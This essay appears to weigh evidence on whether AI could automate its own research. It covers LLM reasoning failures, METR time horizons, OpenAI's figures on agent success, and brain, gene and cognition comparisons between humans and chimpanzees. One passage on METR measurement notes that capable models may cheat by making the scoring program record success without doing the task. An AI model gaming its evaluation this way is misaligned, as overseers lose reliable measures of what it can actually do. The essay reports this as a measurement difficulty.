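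The difference between people and machines is largest in the physical world. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that any teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). In February he had similarly said that no robot can match a cat's physical skills.

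Robots controlled by neural networks alone can do badly even at the Tower of Hanoi. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a Tufts University study of models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The best model succeeded in 34 per cent of attempts with three blocks, and none succeeded with four. A system that combined a neural network with a conventional planning program succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts with three blocks and 78 per cent with four. The study supports Marcus's view that neural networks need help from older kinds of software. It is weaker evidence about language models, which can write such a planning program themselves.

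The evidence on trick questions and picture puzzles has not kept up with the models. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus recommends a long catalogue of reasoning failures compiled by researchers at Caltech and Stanford. The catalogue dates from February 2026, seven months before Astra. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 to over 60 per cent in less time than that, so somebody would have to rerun the catalogue's examples before either side could rely on them.

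### Would the failures come back wherever a problem is new?

The possibility that models mostly match patterns in their training data is a better argument for sceptics than any list of mistakes. If so, models will fail on problems that don't resemble that data, however capable they look on problems that do. Developers can fix a famous failure by training on similar examples, but this may leave the underlying weakness in place, and new failures would keep appearing. This would matter a great deal for an intelligence explosion, because research consists of problems that nobody has solved before.

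Marcus has argued along these lines since at least 2012. In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who think general intelligence has arrived confuse success on tests, many of which developers can game, with flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They accept that language models have solved some open mathematical problems, but regard the models as increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations of intelligence. By November, Marcus was writing mainly about money, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*. He repeated that language models are unreliable and allowed that they may be improving, though perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. Someone could accept these points about reliability and investment and still expect an intelligence explosion in a few years.

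LeCun argues that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence. In a speech reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said that all the text on the public internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a child takes in as much through the eyes in four years. But a byte of visual data isn't equivalent to a byte of text. Most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what the child saw a second earlier, and children born blind develop ordinary human intelligence with far less visual data.

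LeCun also believes that an AI agent has to predict the consequences of its actions and that language models can't. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build "world models" that can make these predictions. The company has raised $1.03 billion, so he has a commercial interest in this view, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have in the opposite one.

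Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that such models can't predict consequences. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation it had invented and used them to plan several moves ahead. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote programs that simulated a maze with moving guards and compared their predictions with what happened. These game worlds are tiny and perfectly regular, so LeCun may still be right about real settings such as kitchens and roads.

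The ARC results also count against the idea that AI will always fail when a problem is new. The semi-private games on which ARC Prize scored Astra were meant to be unfamiliar, and Astra worked out their rules as it played. OpenAI may have trained the model on many similar games, which would make these less new to it than they looked. If so, a new kind of test should bring scores back down, as ARC-AGI-3 did in March. But AI took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and only about six months on ARC-AGI-3.

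### Uneven abilities

The link between the first two premises is also weak. Human abilities tend to go together, so people expect someone who can do hard things to be able to do easy ones. The abilities of AI systems are much more uneven. They depend on what developers trained a system on and the form in which it receives information. It would be normal for a model to prove new theorems but be unable to tie a shoelace, so how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

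An intelligence explosion may not need general intelligence, since on Chalmers's reasoning, skill at AI research could be enough. LeCun says people don't have general intelligence either. He thinks humans are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they can't understand. If he is right, specialised minds have done all the AI research so far.

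He also says that language models are strong where language supports reasoning, as in code, mathematics and law. AI research is mostly code, mathematics and text. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that the models are becoming "really good at generating code", though he denies that this will lead to human-level intelligence. But his reasons apply mainly to the physical world, which a data centre full of automated programmers would rarely have to deal with.

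Errors also matter less in research because researchers can check many of their results. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in only one attempt out of five. If a program can test each answer in seconds, ten attempts will produce at least one correct answer about 89 per cent of the time. This assumes that the attempts fail independently. If a flaw in how the model processes the problem affects every attempt, all ten may fail in the same way, and the sceptics' explanation of the failures becomes important again.

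We can therefore ask of each failure whether it would stop automated research:

- **Letters, long sums and long lists of moves** would not. A short program does all of these perfectly, and the models can write it.
- **Driving and handling objects** would matter mainly if an explosion needed robots to build chip factories.
- **Losing track of earlier reasoning** would do serious damage, since a project depends on what the researcher learned last week. The two ARC harnesses show how large the effect can be, but also that engineers can reduce it without changing the model. Whether models stay reliable over weeks of work is a separate matter.
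- **Not noticing a wrong result** would do the most harm where checking is expensive. If only a large training run can show that an idea fails, a company can't afford ten attempts.
- **Helplessness before a new kind of problem** would keep people in the loop for as long as it lasted, however fast the AI did everything else.

ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about the last of these, because its designers made sure that every game has a solution. In research, people often don't know whether an idea can work at all. A system that couldn't tell a difficult problem from a hopeless one might waste months of scarce compute on the hopeless one.

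## Does success on tests carry over to real research work?

Puzzles and games are short compared with research projects, which can take weeks or months. Whether AI can carry out such projects depends partly on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's time horizons measure this on a set of test tasks, and many forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on them. OpenAI and Google have recently published much less impressive figures on the work their own staff give to AI agents.

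### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to task length, measured by the time people needed. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent success rate, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way.

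Suppose a model succeeds on half of all four-hour tasks (odds of 1 to 1), and its odds of success double each time task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on two-hour tasks (67 per cent), 4 to 1 on one-hour tasks (80 per cent) and 16 to 1 on 15-minute tasks (94 per cent). Its 50 per cent horizon is four hours and its 80 per cent horizon is one hour.

The 50 and 80 per cent horizons can be much further apart. METR first put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models.

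The famous chart plots the 50 per cent horizons. The first four figures below are rounded, as given in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last is for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in spring 2026.

| Model | Date | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
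| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. Published doubling times vary with the starting date. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it got 196 days for the whole series since 2019 but 89 days for the models since 2024. Many later accounts use four months. These rates lead to very different forecasts. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon after a year would be about 58 hours at the slowest rate, 128 hours at the four-month rate and 275 hours at the fastest, which is a range of about one and a half to seven working weeks.

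### Why the measurements ran out

METR can find a model's limit only if some of its test tasks are too hard for the model. In its February 2026 progress report, METR acknowledged that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR had little evidence of how much more the model could do. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," and the confidence interval for the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

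Lee therefore thought that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. Mythos Preview then reached the top of the range that METR can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos is better read as a lower bound than as another point on the trend.

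Cheating makes the problem worse. A capable model may find a way to make the scoring program record a success without doing the task. If METR counts such attempts as failures, it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, but if it counts them as successes, it credits the model for work it didn't do. With so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can change the estimated time horizon by hours. METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust.

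### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published its next attempt, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement.

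In one such task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Yet they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best models had been "clearly below the bar". These judgments can both be true if the newest designs are competent but METR would still not use them. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

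Both parts of this result are less certain than the old chart was in its early years. The lengths of the new tasks are partly estimates, and if METR has overestimated how long people would need, its horizons are too long by the same factor. Ratings by METR's own staff are a reasonable way to judge a test design, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

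The result fits other evidence about where AI is improving fastest. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR gave a similar warning about the doubled pace at Anthropic.

### Inside OpenAI and Google

The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

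Success also depends on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
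| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Writing code for a system that runs on thousands of chips, and that many other programs depend on, is very different from writing a self-contained program that has to pass a test. This difference may help explain the two lowest rates, which are surprising if we think of AI as good at code and bad at everything else.

Naam makes the most forceful sceptical case in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), which converts such figures into time horizons. At an 80 per cent success rate, he puts the horizon on real research tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for tool failures. METR's chart, by contrast, shows an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview.

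To make the comparison fair, Naam used a rule of thumb that the 80 per cent horizon on METR's tasks doubles with every five points on Epoch's capabilities index. This gives a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real one, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the real one. The original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of a fast takeoff, overestimates the real horizon by more than 100 times. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the charts would predict. Google's figures can't confirm this because they cover only one period.

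### How large is the gap?

Much of the 33-fold gap may come from METR and OpenAI basing their times on different people. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer who is new to the problem. Someone who knows the code well can be much faster, and Naam notes that estimates of this difference run as high as tenfold. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, a tenfold difference would reduce the gap to 3.3-fold. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would grow by that much in about seven months. But tenfold is the top of the range, and a smaller difference would leave a larger gap.

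Naam's conclusion about growth depends heavily on the 80 per cent standard. We can see this by fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two categories, using the middle of each range:

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 per cent | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These are rough calculations from two points per month, and the 80 per cent horizons lie well outside the range of task lengths used. They still support Naam's claim that the 80 per cent horizon is short and has barely moved. They also show the 50 per cent horizon growing only slightly more slowly than METR's. Horizons for real work at OpenAI are therefore far shorter than those on the tests at both success rates, but the gap is widening quickly only at 80 per cent.

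A small share of impossible tasks is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours and an 80 per cent horizon of one hour always fails on 15 per cent of real tasks, however short they are, because the request was unclear or a tool broke. To succeed on 80 per cent of all tasks, it must now succeed on 94 per cent of the other tasks. This cuts its 80 per cent horizon from one hour to 15 minutes, but its 50 per cent horizon falls only from four hours to 2.8 hours.

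Now suppose a new model can handle tasks twice as long by METR's measure, but researchers write slightly vaguer requests and the share of hopeless tasks rises to 17 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon then rises only from 15 to 18 minutes. Naam adjusted for such failures and found that his conclusions changed little. But a difference of two percentage points in the adjustment can hide a doubling, and OpenAI's figures are not precise enough to rule that out.

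When assessing the chance of an intelligence explosion, however, it isn't obvious that these failures should be excluded. A good researcher asks what an unclear request means and repairs broken tools. If each of a project's ten steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, the whole project succeeds only about 11 per cent of the time. An AI that fails one short task in five for trivial reasons can save people a lot of work, but it can't run a laboratory without them.

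### How much help do the agents get?

OpenAI's September report said that more than half of its agents' successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026). An intervention could be a one-line correction or a new plan. If most were one-line corrections, better instructions might have made them unnecessary.

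The agents also work with little supervision. By October, OpenAI was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May, and no researcher can closely follow that much work. Some agents that failed alone would presumably have succeeded if a researcher had supervised them like a new employee. The success rates are therefore a better measure of what AI can do on its own than of how useful it is to someone who supervises it closely.

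Old models are less likely to explain OpenAI's October figures, because the figures are recent and its researchers use internal models. A change in which tasks researchers delegate is more plausible, and it could bias the trend in either direction. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which tasks suit the agents and stop delegating the others, which would exaggerate the improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from such changes.

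The researchers find the agents valuable, whatever their success rates. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer combined with a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's members to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 30 per cent of the team's compute. Self-reports like these may exaggerate the agents' value, but some effects can be observed directly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes falling traffic on an internal help channel as agents took over troubleshooting, and one team that closed its support sessions.

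This evidence suggests that the strongest attack on METR's chart goes too far. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are so unrealistic. A program scores them, no other agents interfere, resources are rarely scarce and few mistakes carry a penalty. METR listed these differences itself. They are good reasons to distrust the length of the horizons, but the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so AI has improved at real work as well as on the tests. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, defends the trend but grants that most valuable work is ill-defined and requires context that today's AI handles very badly.

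### Choosing what to try

Unlike most software work, research also requires deciding which ideas to test. METR studied this in July 2026 using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had made 82 improvements, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports METR's estimate that each 1 per cent gain in speed had taken about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Two of the most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

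METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record in the contest. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR's estimate of human costs implies that people would gain about 4 per cent with the full budget, though METR calls that estimate very uncertain. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. Better models followed in September, but this contest should have suited even the earlier ones well, because anyone can measure the result within minutes.

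OpenAI's researchers also find agents better at carrying out ideas than at choosing them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by August they were using agents in every phase of research, but rarely for high-level planning. In November, they still complained that agents had weak judgement and produced plausible-looking work that needed close review. They said people came up with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

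The answer had begun to change with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November. Researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher believed they were better than AI at judging which ideas were worth pursuing, but had no confidence that this would last.

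These are a few people's recollections, and it is often hard to say who had an idea first in a long conversation. But they are more relevant to an intelligence explosion than the rise from 23 to 46 per cent. If people must choose every idea, the pace of research will eventually be limited by how fast they can interpret results and think up new experiments, however fast the engineering gets. AI could remove that limit if it can supply good ideas as well. Judgement might also matter less than researchers think, as Patel argues, if agents had the budget to test thousands of mediocre ideas. The speedrun is weak evidence against this, because cheap tests did not make up for unoriginal ideas, but $10,000 pays for a far smaller search than an AI company could afford.

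### What the explanations predict for 2027

Progress in 2027 should help to separate these explanations, because they imply different changes in the measured results. If METR's four-month doubling continued from Mythos Preview, the 50 per cent horizon on its tasks would be at least 430 hours by October 2027, or almost 11 working weeks. Extending the rough trends in OpenAI's data gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours on real tasks, and an 80 per cent horizon of 26 minutes.

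If tests mainly cover work that a program can score, models should pass longer and longer tests while their ratings on work such as designing evaluations improve much more slowly. The uneven rates at OpenAI should also persist, with monitoring almost fully automated and work on large, interconnected systems still well behind. Companies would get much more engineering done with the same staff, but people would have to check more and more work.

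Vague requests and missing context should be easier to fix. Agents could ask more questions, keep better records of earlier work or read the discussions that shaped a project. The failure rate on the shortest real tasks should then fall first, and the 80 per cent horizon could rise very quickly, because a few hopeless tasks now hold it down. If short tasks still fail about as often at the end of 2027, this explanation is probably wrong, or the problem is much harder to fix than it looks.

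If light supervision explains the gap in OpenAI's statistics instead, agents should do much better when a researcher watches them closely. A company could test this now by assigning the same tasks at random to watched and unwatched agents. In that case, the gap might persist through 2027 simply because OpenAI's researchers would rather have many error-prone agents than supervise a few closely.

If judgement about ideas is the main obstacle, OpenAI and its rivals could automate most of their engineering in 2027 and still rely on people for the central ideas behind their models. The number of experiments would rise much faster than the number of changes that make it into a finished model. Codex's contributions to GPT-6.2 Astra are an early sign that judgement may be becoming less of an obstacle, at least in pretraining. A stronger sign would be an agent that chose its own research question,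 used scarce compute to study it and produced a result that the company used in its next model.

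## How different are human and chimpanzee minds?

Yudkowsky's example works only if the difference between chimpanzees and humans is small. Biologists and psychologists have measured that difference in DNA, brain cells and test scores. It is tiny by some of these measures and very large by others.

Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives. Their lineage split from ours between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, according to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025). A year earlier, *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* put the split at about 7 million years ago. A disagreement of this size is normal, because geneticists estimate such dates partly from the number of mutations since the split, and they don't know the past mutation rate exactly. Chimpanzees aren't our ancestors. They have also evolved since the split,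 and some of the differences between the two species arose in their lineage.

### Three times the brain

The average human brain is about 1,350 cubic centimetres, roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's. *Brain and Immune System Part II* puts the brain of their last common ancestor at 300 to 400 cubic centimetres, so nearly all the growth happened in the human lineage.

Brain volume alone is a poor guide to ability. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that an African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human brain and has about three times as many neurons, the cells that process information. But 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Elephants have far fewer neurons than humans in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, on which reasoning, planning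 and language depend.

The table combines their elephant count with figures from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* and, for the macaque's whole brain, *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*:

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
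| Chimpanzee | 28 billion (estimate) | about 8 billion |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

Humans have about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have nearly five times as many as macaques. By this measure, chimpanzees are closer to humans than to macaques. The ratios are approximate because the figures come from different studies.

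The human brain also seems to have the same parts as a chimpanzee's. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reports that the cortex has the same layers in both species, and the same kinds of cells in similar proportions. Other primates also have the two areas that people use most for language. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a study by Herculano-Houzel's group, finds that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. Humans stand out mainly because they have so many neurons.

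Individual neurons differ somewhat. In every area of the cortex that researchers have compared, human neurons have longer and more branched extensions than chimpanzee neurons, so each can connect with more neurons. Lancaster estimates that the human cortex has about 14 trillion more connections than the chimpanzee cortex, because it has more neurons and each has more connections.

### What the 1 per cent leaves out

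The familiar claim that humans and chimpanzees differ in only 1 or 2 per cent of their DNA comes from lining up matching stretches of the two genomes and counting the letters that differ. The first chimpanzee genome paper, in 2005, reported a difference of 1.23 per cent. *MUMmer4*, which presents a program for comparing genomes, reports 1.93 per cent. The program lined up 16 per cent more sequence, and it may also have counted more of the places where one species has gained or lost a few letters. Both figures exclude DNA that doesn't line up at all.

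Suppose a printer copies a 1,000-page book and gets one letter in 80 wrong. The printer also leaves out 50 pages and prints another 50 twice. If we compare only the pages that correspond, the copy differs from the original by 1.25 per cent. If we include the missing and repeated pages, it differs by more than 10 per cent, although the printer may have made only two more mistakes, one that skipped 50 pages and one that repeated 50.

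Genomes differ in the same two ways, but for a long time researchers could measure only the first properly. Older methods read DNA in short fragments, and researchers couldn't tell where a fragment belonged if the same sequence occurred in hundreds of places. Yoo and colleagues used much longer fragments to produce nearly complete genomes for six ape species. Between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome could not be lined up with the others or did not match them one to one.

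The range of up to 27 per cent covers all the apes in the study, including orangutans and a gibbon, so it doesn't mean that humans and chimpanzees differ by that much. Part of it also reflects the difficulty of lining up repetitive DNA. Yoo and colleagues also found that, on average, about 10 per cent of the sequence in each ape lineage differs in structure from the other lineages.

Much of that 10 per cent is repetitive DNA near the middle and ends of chromosomes, where there are few genes. The genes are much more alike. Each ape species has between 22,000 and 24,000 genes that code for proteins, and each has at least 99 per cent of the corresponding human genes. Compared with humans, the other apes have gained, duplicated or lost slightly more than 1,000 genes. But some of the structurally different regions contain duplicated genes that exist only in humans, and a few of those affect brain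 growth.

### Genes that enlarge the cortex

In a fetus's brain, cells called progenitors divide to produce either more progenitors or neurons. If they produce more progenitors for longer, the brain ends up with more neurons without any change to its basic plan. One extra round in which every progenitor divides into two progenitors could in principle double the number of neurons.

The human gene ARHGAP11B encourages this kind of growth. It began about 5 million years ago as an incomplete copy of another gene, according to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* (Heide and Huttner, 2021). The copy had no effect on progenitors until a single letter changed from C to G, probably some time later. As a result, the cell cuts 55 letters out of the gene's message before making the protein, which changes how the rest of the message is read. The protein therefore ends in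 a sequence of 47 amino acids found only in humans.

Researchers have put the gene into several species that lack it:

| Where they added the gene | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mouse embryos | More progenitors, and folds in the normally smooth cortex in about half the cases |
| Ferret embryos | More progenitors, a longer period of neuron production and more neurons in the upper layers of the cortex |
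| Marmoset fetuses | A larger cortex with folds and more upper-layer neurons |
| Chimpanzee brain organoids | Twice the proportion of basal progenitors, the type most important for growth of the cortex |

The ferret result comes from *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018). The chimpanzee experiment comes from *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* (Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues, 2022). It used organoids, which are clumps of brain-like tissue a few millimetres across, grown from stem cells. In the reverse experiment, Fischer and colleagues blocked the protein in human organoids, and the number of basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level.

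These experiments are good evidence that the gene affects progenitors, but much weaker evidence about intelligence. The organoid experiments lasted days and counted progenitors, so they don't show how many neurons an adult chimpanzee with the gene would have. Adult mice with the gene had larger cortices and did better on tests of cognition, but the same may not be true of chimpanzees. Huttner co-wrote the review and the ferret and organoid studies, so more results from other laboratories would be welcome.

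The evidence on a second group of genes, NOTCH2NL, comes partly from human patients. People have three working copies, which keep progenitors dividing and delay their development into neurons. Human organoids were smaller when researchers deleted most of the copies. Heide and Huttner describe a re-examination of 11 people who had a deletion or duplication in the part of chromosome 1 where the genes lie. All nine who had abnormally small heads lacked at least one of two NOTCH2NL genes. Neighbouring genes were often missing too, so NOTCH2NL may not be the only cause.

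*The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* argues that human-specific genes are probably not essential for most of the expansion of the cortex in human evolution. Chimpanzees have far more cortical neurons than macaques but have none of these genes, so there must be other ways for a cortex to evolve to a larger size, and these may have played a part in humans too.

### The same tests for apes and children

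In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues published one of the broadest comparisons of what apes and people can do. They gave chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children the same 16 tasks. Some tested how they understood the physical world, including space, quantities, and cause and effect. Others tested social skills, such as learning a solution by watching someone or working out what another individual intends.

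According to the summary in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children and the chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better than both ape species on the social ones. Herrmann's group took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence, which should have put the children ahead on both kinds of task.

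This argument depends on the ages of those tested. It compares ten-year-old chimpanzees, which are nearly grown, with children of two and a half, who have barely started to count. The equal physical scores show that the human advantage appears first in social skills, but they don't show that adults of the two species are equally good at physical problems. The social tasks may also have been harder for the apes because the experimenters were human, so only the children were tested by their own species.

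The tests may also miss much of what a larger brain can do. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tasks. If macaques can match chimpanzees with about a fifth as many cortical neurons, equal scores for a chimpanzee and a child are weak evidence that their minds are alike.

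A chimpanzee beat university students on a memory test. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes six chimpanzees, three mothers and their young, that had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest version of the test, five numerals appeared for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. A random guess had a 1 in 120 chance of being right.

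When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, nine students got about 80 per cent right, as did a young chimpanzee called Ayumu, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look around the screen, the students' score fell to about 40 per cent, but Ayumu still got nearly 80 per cent. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better memory for numerals than human adults.

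However, Ayumu had practised for much longer. After long training on easier versions, each chimpanzee completed ten sessions of 50 trials in the final test, whereas each student had a single session. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people both became as accurate as Ayumu after practising. With only two people, this shows that humans can reach his level, but not how many would. The original study also compared nine students with the best of the chimpanzees. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

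Chimpanzees' results are less dramatic on ordinary tests of working memory, the ability to hold a few things in mind while using them. In one experiment, chimpanzees searching boxes for food had to remember which ones they had already tried. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own* reports that the best remembered at least four boxes and one young animal remembered more than seven. In the University of St Andrews' *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, Christoph Voelter, one of the researchers, compared their performance to that of seven-year-old children. So chimpanzees don't have superhuman memories, but limited working memory is unlikely to be the main reason they don't do arithmetic or build houses.

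### Kind or degree

Charles Darwin thought the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, was "one of degree and not of kind". Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that he was wrong. They accept that animals notice relations between things they can see, such as one object being larger than another or two looking the same. But they think only humans can reason about relations between relations.

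For example, preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. A bird doesn't look like a dog, or a nest like a doghouse, so the children have to see that the relation between animal and home is the same in both pairs. Penn and colleagues think this ability also underlies logic, ideas about invisible causes such as gravity, and an understanding of other minds.

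Some animals pass a test that seems to require a concept of sameness. The experimenter shows a pair of identical objects, AA, and the animal must choose another identical pair, BB, instead of a mixed pair, CD. If the first pair is mixed, the animal must choose the mixed pair. Chimpanzees, orangutans, a gorilla, baboons and even pigeons have passed some version. But Penn and colleagues point out that an animal can pass without any concept of sameness, just by registering how much variety each pair has and choosing the one most like the first.

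An experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues suggests that baboons do this. Two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. The experimenters then reduced the sample display to two icons. This hardly affected the people's performance, because for people "different" means the same thing however many icons there are. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were alike, but only guessed when they were different. On entropy, a standard measure of variety, 16 different icons score 4, two different icons score 1 and any number of identical icons score 0. The baboons could apparently tell a score of 4 from 0, but not 1 from 0.

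The experiment is persuasive about these two baboons but is weaker evidence about apes, some of which have passed the test with only two objects. Penn and colleagues answer that an ape could still be comparing amounts of variety. If so, the test can't show whether apes understand relations between relations. The claim of a sharp break therefore rests largely on the absence of better evidence from animals and on how early and easily children make such comparisons.

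*On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) suggests that animals might do better if they first had the kinds of experience that prepare children for this sort of thinking. *Taking symbols for granted?* (Lupyan, 2008) accepts that animals lack the ability but asks whether people get it from external symbols, such as words. Chimpanzees with some experience of plastic tokens as symbols have passed the two-object test, which supports this idea. But the orangutans and the gorilla passed without that training, so symbols may help without being necessary.

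### Planning, signals and beliefs

Evidence from outside these matching tests increasingly supports Darwin's view. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, a 2020 review, describes wild chimpanzees that seem to plan a day ahead by building their night nests in the direction of the tree where they will feed in the morning. They also direct information to group members who don't have it, and take turns when they communicate, somewhat as people do in conversation. The nests are weaker evidence, because an ape that stopped for the night on its way to food would leave the same pattern.

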